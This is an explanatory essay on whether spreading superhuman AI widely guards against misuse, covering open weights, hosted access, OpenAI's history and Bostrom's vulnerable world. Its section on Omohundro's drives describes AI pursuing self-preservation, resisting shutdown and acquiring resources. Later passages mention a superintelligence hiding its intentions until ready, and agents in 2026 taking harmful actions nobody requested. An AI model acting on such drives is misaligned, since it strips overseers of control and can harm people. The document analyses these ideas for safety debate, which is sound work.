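# Does spreading superhuman AI widely protect against its misuse?

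## What dispersal means and where the claim comes from

Superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) does intellectual work better than the most capable people. Some researchers and company founders believe the main near-term danger of such systems is that people will misuse them. They argue that the best protection is dispersal, which means giving the systems to as many people as possible so that no person or group gains a decisive advantage. The opposite policy is centralised control, where a company, a government or a small group decides who may use the most capable AI and for what. In its 2015 founding statement, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for spreading AI broadly, but the ideas in the dispute are older than that.

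The claim is that people misusing superhuman tools are the danger to worry about first, ahead of machines that follow their own drives, and that wide access protects against this misuse. The second part needs its own argument, because fear of misuse is also an obvious reason to restrict access.

Concern about people misusing machines has a long history. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that the machine's danger to society comes from "what man makes of it", a line that the introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeats. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a modern case for dispersal as the remedy. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break the AI-risk arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and conclusions. According to that analysis,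 LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks, including AI-made bioweapons and rogue superintelligence, are overstated and manageable. One of his premises was that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the technology industry, so no single actor will keep a decisive advantage. Another was that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

Koçak and colleagues contrast this view with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled permanently. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a large population of good AI systems can make a catastrophic failure recoverable. Across the podcast's whole debate on existential risk, causal beliefs and forecasts made up about two-thirds of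 the root disagreements (those that do not derive from another disagreement), and values made up only 11 per cent. The language models also filled in premises that speakers had left unstated, and the method does not test whether any premise is true. Still, if the disagreement really is about causes and forecasts, evidence should be able to narrow it.

### Amplified people

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the hopeful picture of people with superhuman tools the name "intelligence amplification" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and listed several routes to it. One was to build a thinking machine that acts in people's place. Another was intelligence amplification, which means giving people tools that raise what they can think out and do.

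He counted ordinary computing as an early case. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He proposed mixed human and computer teams at chess tournaments, software that would make working groups cleverer than their members, and decision aids in which the user and the program guide each other. He also thought this approach much easier than pure AI, because it builds on a mind that already works.

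Vinge had hoped that amplification would turn out clearly safer, but he admitted that he could not show it. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself worried that millions of years of evolution have taught people to see competition as deadly, and he thought that a creature built from scratch might prove more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

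Dispersal answers the worry about an elite, because there is no elite if everyone's abilities rise together. *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014) takes this idea to its limit by proposing that nobody should ever become superintelligent relative to anyone else. Dispersal does not address the worry about violence. Amplifying everyone's abilities also amplifies those of violent people, and safety then depends on whether the others can stop them.

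### Machine drives

Vinge also denied that a machine far more intelligent than humans would remain their tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, the diagnosis is wrong, or at best true for a short while.

The standard argument on this point comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, uses "drives" for tendencies that an advanced AI system will have "unless explicitly counteracted". These are goals such as self-preservation or gaining resources, which a system might pursue without anybody telling it to. His example was a chess-playing robot. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper, explains the reasoning step by step.

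1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. It does not matter what the goal is or how engineers built the system.
2. Better algorithms would improve its play in every future game, so the goal favours self-improvement.
3. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles for ever. A system that examines its own design has reason to remove such flaws, and it ends up acting as if it maximised a single measure of value, a utility function.
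4. A robot with a different utility function would stop pursuing chess, so the present goal favours protecting the present utility function. (Omohundro allowed for a few odd exceptions, such as a system whose goal refers to its own stored goal.)
5. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so the goal favours resisting the switch.
6. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so the goal favours acquiring them, whoever gets hurt.

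None of this requires malice. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to step 5 and said that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) argues that more computing power will never lead a chess program to stop someone from pulling its plug. The program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers gave it to search, and that space doesn't include stopping someone. This seems right about a conventional chess engine, but it is a much weaker argument about AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating computers and other tools. The space an agent searches already includes files, networks and other machines.

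A more modest objection still holds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that resources and continued operation could help a system with its task, but whether it pursues them depends on the system and its constraints, so the argument does not show that every capable AI must seek power. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that systems that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. If so, a world with many competing systems is not obviously safer from the systems' own drives than a world with few.

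The diagnosis therefore depends heavily on whether developers counteract the drives, which is Omohundro's proviso. If they do, the result is a very capable system that does what its controllers want, and the concern shifts to the controllers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes this as a dilemma. Without alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, humanity risks an AI takeover, but alignment would give some humans power that plausibly no human can be trusted with. If developers do not counteract the drives, wide access helps little, because it distributes more copies of the system that is going wrong. This concern is not purely theoretical, since in the 2026 incidents AI agents took harmful actions that nobody had asked for.

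### Four things that can spread

Companies that promise "wide access" to AI have meant several different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sorts these promises into four kinds: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits and its governance. It also shows that these can conflict, for instance when the public would prefer restrictions on a system that developers want to share. To assess whether wide access protects against misuse, it is more useful to distinguish owning a copy of a model from being able to build a new one.

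Hosted access spreads the *use* of a model. The model runs on its provider's computers, and people send it requests over the internet. The provider can monitor, limit or cut off their use. Most chatbot users have this kind of access.

*Possession* spreads through open weights. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it, including its safeguards, and nobody can recall it afterwards. Intermediate arrangements, such as limiting downloads to approved applicants, do not always hold. Seger and colleagues report that Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, and that the weights were circulating publicly a week later.

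*Production* spreads when many developers, each with their own computing power, can make new models. LeCun's premise that breakthroughs move quickly through the technology industry is about production, which could spread to a dozen firms while everyone else remained a customer. A project with many contributors can still be a single producer. More than a thousand volunteers developed BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, but one company coordinated the project and the French government funded it.

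*Authority* over the rules is the power to decide who may build, own and use which systems. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) observes that "democratization" in the AI industry often means only making AI open and accessible, which leaves out collective decision-making. For example, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, gave his objection to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world" as a reason for publishing his company's models. Seger and colleagues note that he did not say how, or by whom, such an important decision should be made. Publishing the models spread possession of them, but authority stayed with the company that decided to publish.

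Many people can use a model while one company controls it. Suppose a company hosts a superhuman model that a billion people use every day, among them farmers, lawyers and members of parliament. (Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more.) The company can still withdraw the model from any one of them, or from a whole country, at any time. It can also change the advice they get by retraining the model, and keep a stronger version for its own staff. The users may well be a check on one another, but they are a poor check on the company, because the first thing they would lose in a serious dispute with it is access to the model.

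Publishing the weights would remove the provider's ability to cut off access, at least for users who can afford the hardware to run the model. Those users would still depend on whoever has the computing power to train newer models.

### Two kinds of misuse

Misuse here means a person or group using AI to cause harm intentionally. It can happen even when the system works exactly as its makers intended. Whether dispersal protects against misuse depends on the position of the person or group responsible.

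In one case, the person who misuses the AI is one of many users and has no special position, only access and the wish to do great damage. Seger and colleagues mention AI tools for drug discovery, which help a fairly small circle of researchers but which someone could use to find poisons instead. The more people have such a tool, the more likely it is that one of them wants to do harm with it.

In the other case, the few who control superhuman AI use it to dominate everyone else. They might use it to watch, outmanoeuvre and finally rule the rest of society. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes a milder version of this danger, in which power and resources concentrate in groups that own powerful AI or have access to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if only a small group has superintelligent advice,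 the rest of society may find it hard to hold that group to account. Catalogues of misuse tend to leave this danger out. For example, the contents page of Bengio and colleagues lists criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, but has no separate heading for a seizure of power by a model's owners.

A measure against one of these harms can make the other worse. To catch the lone poisoner, a provider reads requests, checks identities and cuts people off, all of which works best if nobody can get the model elsewhere. Would-be rulers would want the same records and the same power to cut people off. Publishing the model's weights takes these tools away from the provider, even when they are needed to stop the poisoner. Similarly, limits on computing power keep dangerous people from building large models but also keep the number of builders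 small.

The two harms can also overlap. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that if many people have access to a general AI system, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest, so an ordinary user might seek domination as well as destruction.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a middle course: give many more people superintelligent advice, but withhold particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design biological weapons. Somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous, and the withholding is hard to enforce once users can alter the model themselves. The proposal therefore again depends on hosted access and on someone to set the rules, and it matters who that is. Seger and colleagues would have the public decide through democratic processes, and they accept that the public may choose restriction, as it has with some medicines. Vinge saw the difficulty in 1993, when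 he wrote that software for group decisions, if used in politics, would simply enforce the power of those who make the rules.

### How capable the systems are, and what evidence there is

AI can now fairly be called superhuman at some kinds of intellectual work, but not yet at others. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Several companies had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The same systems failed at some seemingly easy tasks, such as counting objects in a picture. By October 2026 newer systems had well surpassed those results.

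Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capability grows quickly, evidence about risk comes slowly, and both acting early and waiting can go wrong. There are eight kinds of evidence on dispersal, and not all of them bear on the same part of the claim.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theoretical argument | Which premises each side needs | How likely those premises are |
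| A mathematical model | Who gains from a restriction under stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold |
| Past technologies: nuclear weapons, encryption, drones | How control and spread worked out before | Whether AI is similar enough |
| Experiments that give some people AI and others none | How much access raises the chance of completing a task | What determined attackers would do outside the laboratory |
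| Measurements of spread | How soon a capability reaches models that anyone can download, and what hardware they need | Whether faster spread makes people safer |
| Incident records | That a kind of harm has happened | How much went unreported, and what has yet to happen |
| Release decisions | What followed when a company restricted or opened a model | What the opposite decision would have led to |
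| Forecasts and opinion surveys | What informed people expect | Whether they are right |

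## The case that many equally equipped people check one another

The theoretical case for spreading superhuman AI widely starts from an analogy with ordinary society, where most people are decent and together restrain the few who are not. The argument depends on four premises.

1. Most people do not want to cause mass harm or to rule everyone else.
2. If these people have powerful AI, they can use it to detect and resist those who do.
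3. If everyone has roughly equal AI, no person or group can dominate the rest.
4. Concentrated power has done more harm in the past than dispersed power, so dispersal is the better bet when the evidence is unclear.

The founders of OpenAI gave the argument its best-known form. In December 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chairs, whether their work would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements" (quoted in Slate Star Codex, *Should AI Be Open?*, 2015), and he expected many AIs to stop an occasional bad actor in the same way. He was far more afraid of a single AI much more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it failed or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. Musk also preferred many AIs to a few, and wanted each to extend an individual person's will.

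In March 2016, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, drafted a reply to a magazine's fact checker, reprinted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check, though he did not claim to have all the answers. This adds a condition, roughly equal capability, that is much harder to bring about than wide access.

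### Whether well-meaning users can stop the others

Hardly anyone disputes that most people are decent, but that doesn't explain how they would protect one another. Citizens usually contain violent criminals by paying for police and courts, which have more force and information than any one criminal, rather than by being as well armed as the criminals. They use elections and laws to restrain the police. Altman's comparison therefore supports giving protectors an advantage, which is different from giving everyone the same tools.

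Having more defenders does help in some fields. If one person finds a flaw in a widely used program and reports it, everyone who installs the repair is safer. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, makes this point in *Plural AI* (2026), his case for broad access to many different models. He argues that broad access is the best way to let defenders secure their own sites, and he thinks software defence has the advantage in the long run. But he expects intrusions to get worse first, because attackers adapt quickly and defenders take time to deploy what they have. He also points out that many current attackers trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards, so keeping weights private does not stop them.

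The delay in fixing flaws matters even if attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day. An attacker can use it that day, while a hospital has to find the flaw, test a repair and install it on equipment it cannot easily switch off. This is a reason to give defenders the model first, which means unequal access for a while. In a comment to the US government on open weights, OpenAI (2024) similarly proposed early access for operators of critical infrastructure.

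The argument is harder to make for biology. According to the same comment, protection against AI-assisted biological threats may require measures unrelated to AI, such as screening orders for synthetic genetic material and improving how health systems spot new outbreaks. A household can do neither, even with an excellent AI model. Whether decent users can resist destructive ones thus depends on the offence–defence balance in each field, meaning the resources an attack takes compared with those needed to prevent it or repair the damage.

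### Whether access makes people equals

Two people with the same model can have very unequal power, because the number of copies each can run at once depends on computing power. The owner of a data centre can set a hundred thousand copies to work on one plan, while someone with one computer can run far fewer. Checks among humans work partly because each person can do only so much alone and needs other people's cooperation, but a person with enough computing power needs less of it.

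A large population of users can make up for weaker AI only if they can divide the work effectively. Many people can look for software flaws in different places, much as a thousand ordinary people will search a forest faster than one expert tracker. But outplanning a strategist who has much better AI may be more like chess, where a thousand average players in consultation will probably still lose to a grandmaster.

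If AI progress accelerates, a constant delay before public release can leave the public further behind the makers. Suppose a single number measured capability and doubled every *d* months, and the public always received each model *L* months after its makers had it. The makers would then be ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. With a six-month doubling time and a six-month delay, they would be twice as capable as the public. If progress sped up until the number doubled every month, the same delay would make them 64 times as capable. Real capability does not reduce to one number, so this example is only illustrative.

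However, checking does not always require equal capability. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an example from 2026 in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted a policy that could silently worsen some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers criticised the policy and the company reversed it. The critics did not need a model as good as Anthropic's, but they had to know about the policy and the company had to care what they thought. Criticism would count for much less against an owner of superhuman AI who no longer needed customers, staff or public approval.

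Konwinski's argument for access has little to do with a balance of power. He thinks safety comes from error correction, as in medicine and aviation, where many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, and he does not want openness regardless of the risks. He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share large computing resources and the most advanced models. He admits that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies. It would therefore check those companies' mistakes more than their power, and it would need to be open to perhaps several thousand researchers rather than to everyone.

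Naam also accepts less than equality among all people. He considers competition between several companies with closed models much safer than a single laboratory, and thinks open weights further reduce the danger of monopoly. He would like developers to use their AIs to check one another. This needs only a handful of producers at about the same level, which is much more realistic than billions of equally equipped people. It protects the public as long as the producers are real rivals, but does little if they share an interest against the public.

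Publishing weights would make users, though perhaps not all of them, less dependent on those producers. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that the open-source software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. Something similar could happen with open weights, since using them independently takes hardware and skill.

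### If one system improves itself much faster

Cortese's proposal, that nobody should become superintelligent relative to anyone else, is the most thorough attempt to keep everyone equal while AI improves. An AI that can rewrite itself to become more intelligent would do so in increments. At each increment, it would have to devise a test of whether human intelligence matches its own, then find a way to raise people to its next level by changing their nervous systems with biological, neurological or very small-scale technology. Because the AI must raise people as part of improving itself, in theory it never leaves them behind.

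He concedes that an AI can change itself faster than a person can. An AI is software, so once it has identified a change, it only has to edit a file. A person would also need a way to physically change their brain, and might no longer be the same person if it changed too quickly. He proposes gradual mind uploading, in which computer simulations replace parts of the brain one at a time until people can alter themselves as easily as the AI can. Nobody can do this yet, and AI continues to advance in the meantime.

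Even with the technology, the scheme has two serious problems. First, a developer who left out the human step would get ahead of everyone who included it. Cortese sees this difficulty in a rival proposal, an international ban on self-improving AI, because a developer who broke the ban could soon become too strong to punish, but it applies equally to his own scheme. Second, the AI would have to keep the human step every time it rewrote itself. Yet Cortese agrees with critics who doubt that a goal can survive repeated rewriting, and he thinks it would be unethical to fix an AI's goals permanently. The theory also has a gap, because he treats intelligence as roughly equivalent to control, meaning the ability to change the world, but two equally intelligent people have very different amounts of control if one commands an army.

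The argument for spreading AI widely would fail if AI capability jumped suddenly and nothing kept people equally equipped. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made this his main point in *Should AI Be Open?*, published six days after OpenAI announced its founding. He worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from animal-level to superhuman intelligence in perhaps a month. He argued that it would then hardly matter whether everyone had an AI, because there would be little time between the first useful system and the point at which nobody controls any of them.

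Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay also describes a race between two developers. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, so he tests his system for years. Dr. Amoral doesn't bother with testing. If Dr. Good publishes his designs while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches the system on. Openness therefore lets the most careless developer decide when the AI is switched on, even if nearly everyone else is careful. This objection applies even if nobody is malicious, so it can't be answered by pointing out that most people are decent.

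Alexander granted that openness makes the most sense if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, because the danger is then that one owner gains too much power. But he thought governments would deal with that danger, just as they had threatened to break up Microsoft. This is the weaker part of his essay, because it assumes that the government notices in time and is not itself the group trying to take power.

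Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had petitioned for transparency in AI, replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2016). He predicted that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, in which case Dr. Amoral could not simply download it and start. Alexander has since largely accepted the point. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he explains that he and other early critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could run a leading laboratory. Instead, people who download a model can use it but cannot build a better one.

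That makes open weights less dangerous than Alexander feared in 2015. It also makes them a weaker check, because people who cannot improve their own AI will fall behind anyone who can.

### How OpenAI moved to hosted access

OpenAI's founders planned for exceptions to openness from the beginning. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the founding announcement as promising AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reprints the same wording. The version now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) omits "safely" and reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The announcement also said OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

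The emails of OpenAI's founders show that they never meant to disperse authority. In June 2015 Altman told Musk that he wanted to use AI for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". In the same message he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, decide what was good for the world when this was not obvious. OpenAI likewise said on an early mission page that it expected to have formal procedures for keeping some technologies private on safety grounds.

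On 2 January 2016, within weeks of the publication of Alexander's essay, a correspondent sent Musk a link to it, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered the same morning. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever accepted that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI, which might then go through a hard takeoff. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. "Open", he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and the company did not have to share the science. He still favoured sharing in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered his email with "Yup".

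The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work had shaped Alexander's worries, drew a similar distinction between the near and distant future. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) found that the short-term effects of more openness were mostly beneficial in expectation, but that the longer-term effects were complex.

Financial needs then pushed OpenAI in the same direction as safety concerns. OpenAI (2024) says its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need vast computing power and billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected a non-profit to raise. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company within the non-profit, with a limit on investors' returns. That year it released in stages GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse.

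OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and customers could reach it only through the company's servers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would help pay for research, most people could not afford to run such large models anyway, and the company could respond to misuse, whereas it could never withdraw a published model. Only the last reason concerns misuse, and the company later supplied evidence for it. In its comment to the US government, OpenAI reported that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked attackers who were using its models for cyber operations. It could not have done this if the attackers had been running the weights themselves. The example shows that a provider can cut off attackers it has identified, but not whether they then turned to another model.

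Altman has since spoken more favourably of openness. In January 2025 he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology, and admitted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 OpenAI signed an industry letter defending open weights. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world must choose between "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and notes that OpenAI still keeps its models proprietary. Hundreds of millions of people can use those models, which does disperse access, but users of a hosted service are very different from Brockman's many agents with about the same capabilities.

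### The record of concentrated power

The newer advocates rely most on the premise about history. In a July 2026 essay, Naam contrasts a "Singleton" world, whose safety depends on one supremely powerful and well-designed AI, with a "Plural" world of many AIs in many hands. He argues that concentrated power caused some of the last century's greatest catastrophes, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. He concludes that anyone who wants to restrict access should bear the burden of proof. In the November interview, he adds that Pope Alexander VI demanded full control over printing presses in 1501, arguing that they could spread serious evils, and that Martin Luther later used them to break the Church's monopoly.

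Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who writes in a personal capacity, makes a related argument in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*. He points out that real threats have often been used to justify losses of liberty that people later regretted. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the US National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. Barak thinks the United States has lasted because of its checks and balances, since not all its presidents were saints or geniuses. He wants developers to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, because he doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future. He admits that concentrated power may be the default, as better AI requires ever larger data centres. He leaves it to people, institutions and legislators to choose otherwise, and does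 not describe a mechanism.

These examples are good evidence against trusting a small group with unlimited power, but much weaker evidence for giving everyone every capability. Naam and Barak mostly compare dictatorships with democracies, and democracies spread votes and free speech widely while keeping the most destructive weapons under state control. The record therefore supports spreading authority over AI more clearly than spreading possession of the most dangerous models. One reader of Naam's July essay made this point by asking people to imagine a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

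Naam answers that AI is an information technology, more like the printing press and the internet than nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair for a system that answers questions, but less convincing for AI agents that can break into computers by themselves. He says he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Taken literally, this condition would not cover a person using a model to kill a million people, which is the kind of misuse that worries many of his opponents.

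### Whether to wait for a warning

By August 2026 Alexander no longer opposed open weights, and his Astral Codex Ten essay describes him as neutral. He values open weights because he thinks they are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. He doubts they can last, but he would not put political effort into banning them now.

He reasons that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after one, so campaigners should push for early action only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He thinks an AI takeover is such a case, because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready. But he argues that human misuse would give warnings. Criminal hackers would do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. AI would make biological attacks twice as effective before it made them a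 thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come before a catastrophic one.

The best objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody might attempt one while AI's effects grow from small to enormous. If, for illustration, serious attempts occurred at random about once every five years and this period lasted one year, the chance of at least one attempt, and so of a warning, would be only about 18 per cent. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that the hacking alone would get people's attention.

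A harder problem for his plan is that a government warned by a disaster can ban further releases, but it cannot recall the model that caused the disaster once people have downloaded the weights.

Alexander also takes comfort from his estimate that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If the closed models are safe, they can use that time to warn people and prepare defences against a dangerous open model. But this protection comes from a few companies staying ahead, and a company could also use that six-month lead against the public.

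## The case that one destructive user is enough

Alexander's plan of waiting for a warning works only if the first disasters are small enough to survive and learn from. Many critics of dispersal worry about technologies that would let one person do enormous and permanent damage on the first attempt. If such a technology exists, it matters much less that most people are decent.

Decent people usually prevail over destructive ones because they outnumber them, as in an election, or because they can repair the damage, as when a bank refunds stolen money. But someone can start a pandemic without outnumbering or overpowering anyone. Millions of well-meaning people with excellent AI could help catch the attacker beforehand or limit the spread of the disease, but they could not bring back the dead. One successful attack could therefore do irreversible harm even if they had stopped ninety-nine others.

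How hard it is to stop every attacker depends on the offence–defence balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, measure it as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which an attacker can expect a given degree of success. If the defender spends $1 million and an attacker needs $3 million to succeed, the ratio is one third. A higher ratio means an easier attack. The balance also depends on the attacker's purpose, since killing a city's inhabitants may take far less than the army needed to rule them.

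### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom considers this luck, because nobody knew in advance that physics would make the weapons hard to build.

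In his imagined world, the physicist who discovers the easy method cannot keep it secret for long. To persuade colleagues to stop their research, he has to tell them why, and other scientists will find the method anyway. Governments could ban glass, but pieces would still be lying around everywhere. Almost nobody would want cities destroyed, but eventually some people would do it out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen, and hundreds of cities could be lost.

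Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

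The hypothesis concerns a world with three features, all of which the present one has:

- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

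A technology can be dangerous in this way even if it is harder to make than the glass-and-battery bomb. Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could instead make a germ that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

He doubts that persuasion or punishment would help much. Halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a new weapon might need hundreds of willing users or just one. Punishment does not deter people who are prepared to die.

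That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance as general remedies. As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Every country would have to take part, since an attacker could otherwise work from one that refused.

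Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help intolerant majorities suppress everyone else. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that things could be done better. He also thinks the world may have to build the system before it knows whether it needs it, because the warning could come only hours or days ahead. But a would-be dictator could make use of a surveillance system kept on standby. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone can operate it.

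Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true, and he gives no overall verdict on the remedies. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's argument only partly supports centralised control, because he describes another kind of black ball, a weapon that gives powerful states a strong reason to strike first. Keeping such a weapon in few hands would not make it safe.

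### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why the number of users matters. Suppose *N* people have a powerful AI, and each has the same chance *p* of using it to cause a catastrophe in a given year. Each person's chance of not doing so is 1 − *p*. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

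1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Let *p* be one in a billion, a number chosen only for illustration. The table also shows what happens if defences stop 99 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

| Users | Yearly chance of a catastrophe without defences | With defences that stop 99 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 0.1% |
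| 1 billion | 63% | 1% |

Even a yearly chance of 1 per cent adds up to almost 10 per cent over a decade. If there were a billion users and better AI raised *p* to one in a hundred million, defences would have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts to keep the yearly chance at 1 per cent.

The formula keeps *p* fixed while *N* grows. Supporters of dispersal would dispute this, because they think additional users make everyone safer and so lower *p*. Going from a thousand users to a billion multiplies *N* by a million, so the extra users would have to make each person's chance of causing a catastrophe a million times smaller just to keep the total risk the same.

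Assuming that everyone has the same *p* makes little difference when the individual chances are small, because the result then depends almost entirely on their sum. A billion users of whom a few are very dangerous and most are harmless give about the same answer as a billion identical users whose chances have the same sum. The differences between people matter more when access is restricted. Excluding only the few dangerous people would remove most of the risk, but random exclusion would have to cover nearly everyone to have the same effect. The thousand people who keep access may also be unusual, and may have a better opportunity than others to abuse it.

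The independence assumption is more doubtful, because attackers copy one another and a trick that gets around one model's safeguards may work for thousands of people. If the average *p* stays the same, this clustering raises both the chance of a year without any catastrophe and the chance of several catastrophes at once, which defenders may find much harder to handle.

### How many people would try

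The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured. *p* combines the fraction of people who want to cause a catastrophe, how often they try and how often they succeed. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual. Among a billion users, that would be more than a thousand people. If one of them succeeded each year on average, *p* would be one in a billion.

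However, very few groups are known to have seriously pursued killing on that scale. Bostrom names two that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them: Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Suppose these were the only serious attempts in thirty years, an average of one every fifteen years. If AI made every such attempt succeed but did not make attempts more common, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be about 6 per cent instead of 63 per cent, which still adds up to almost an even chance over a decade.

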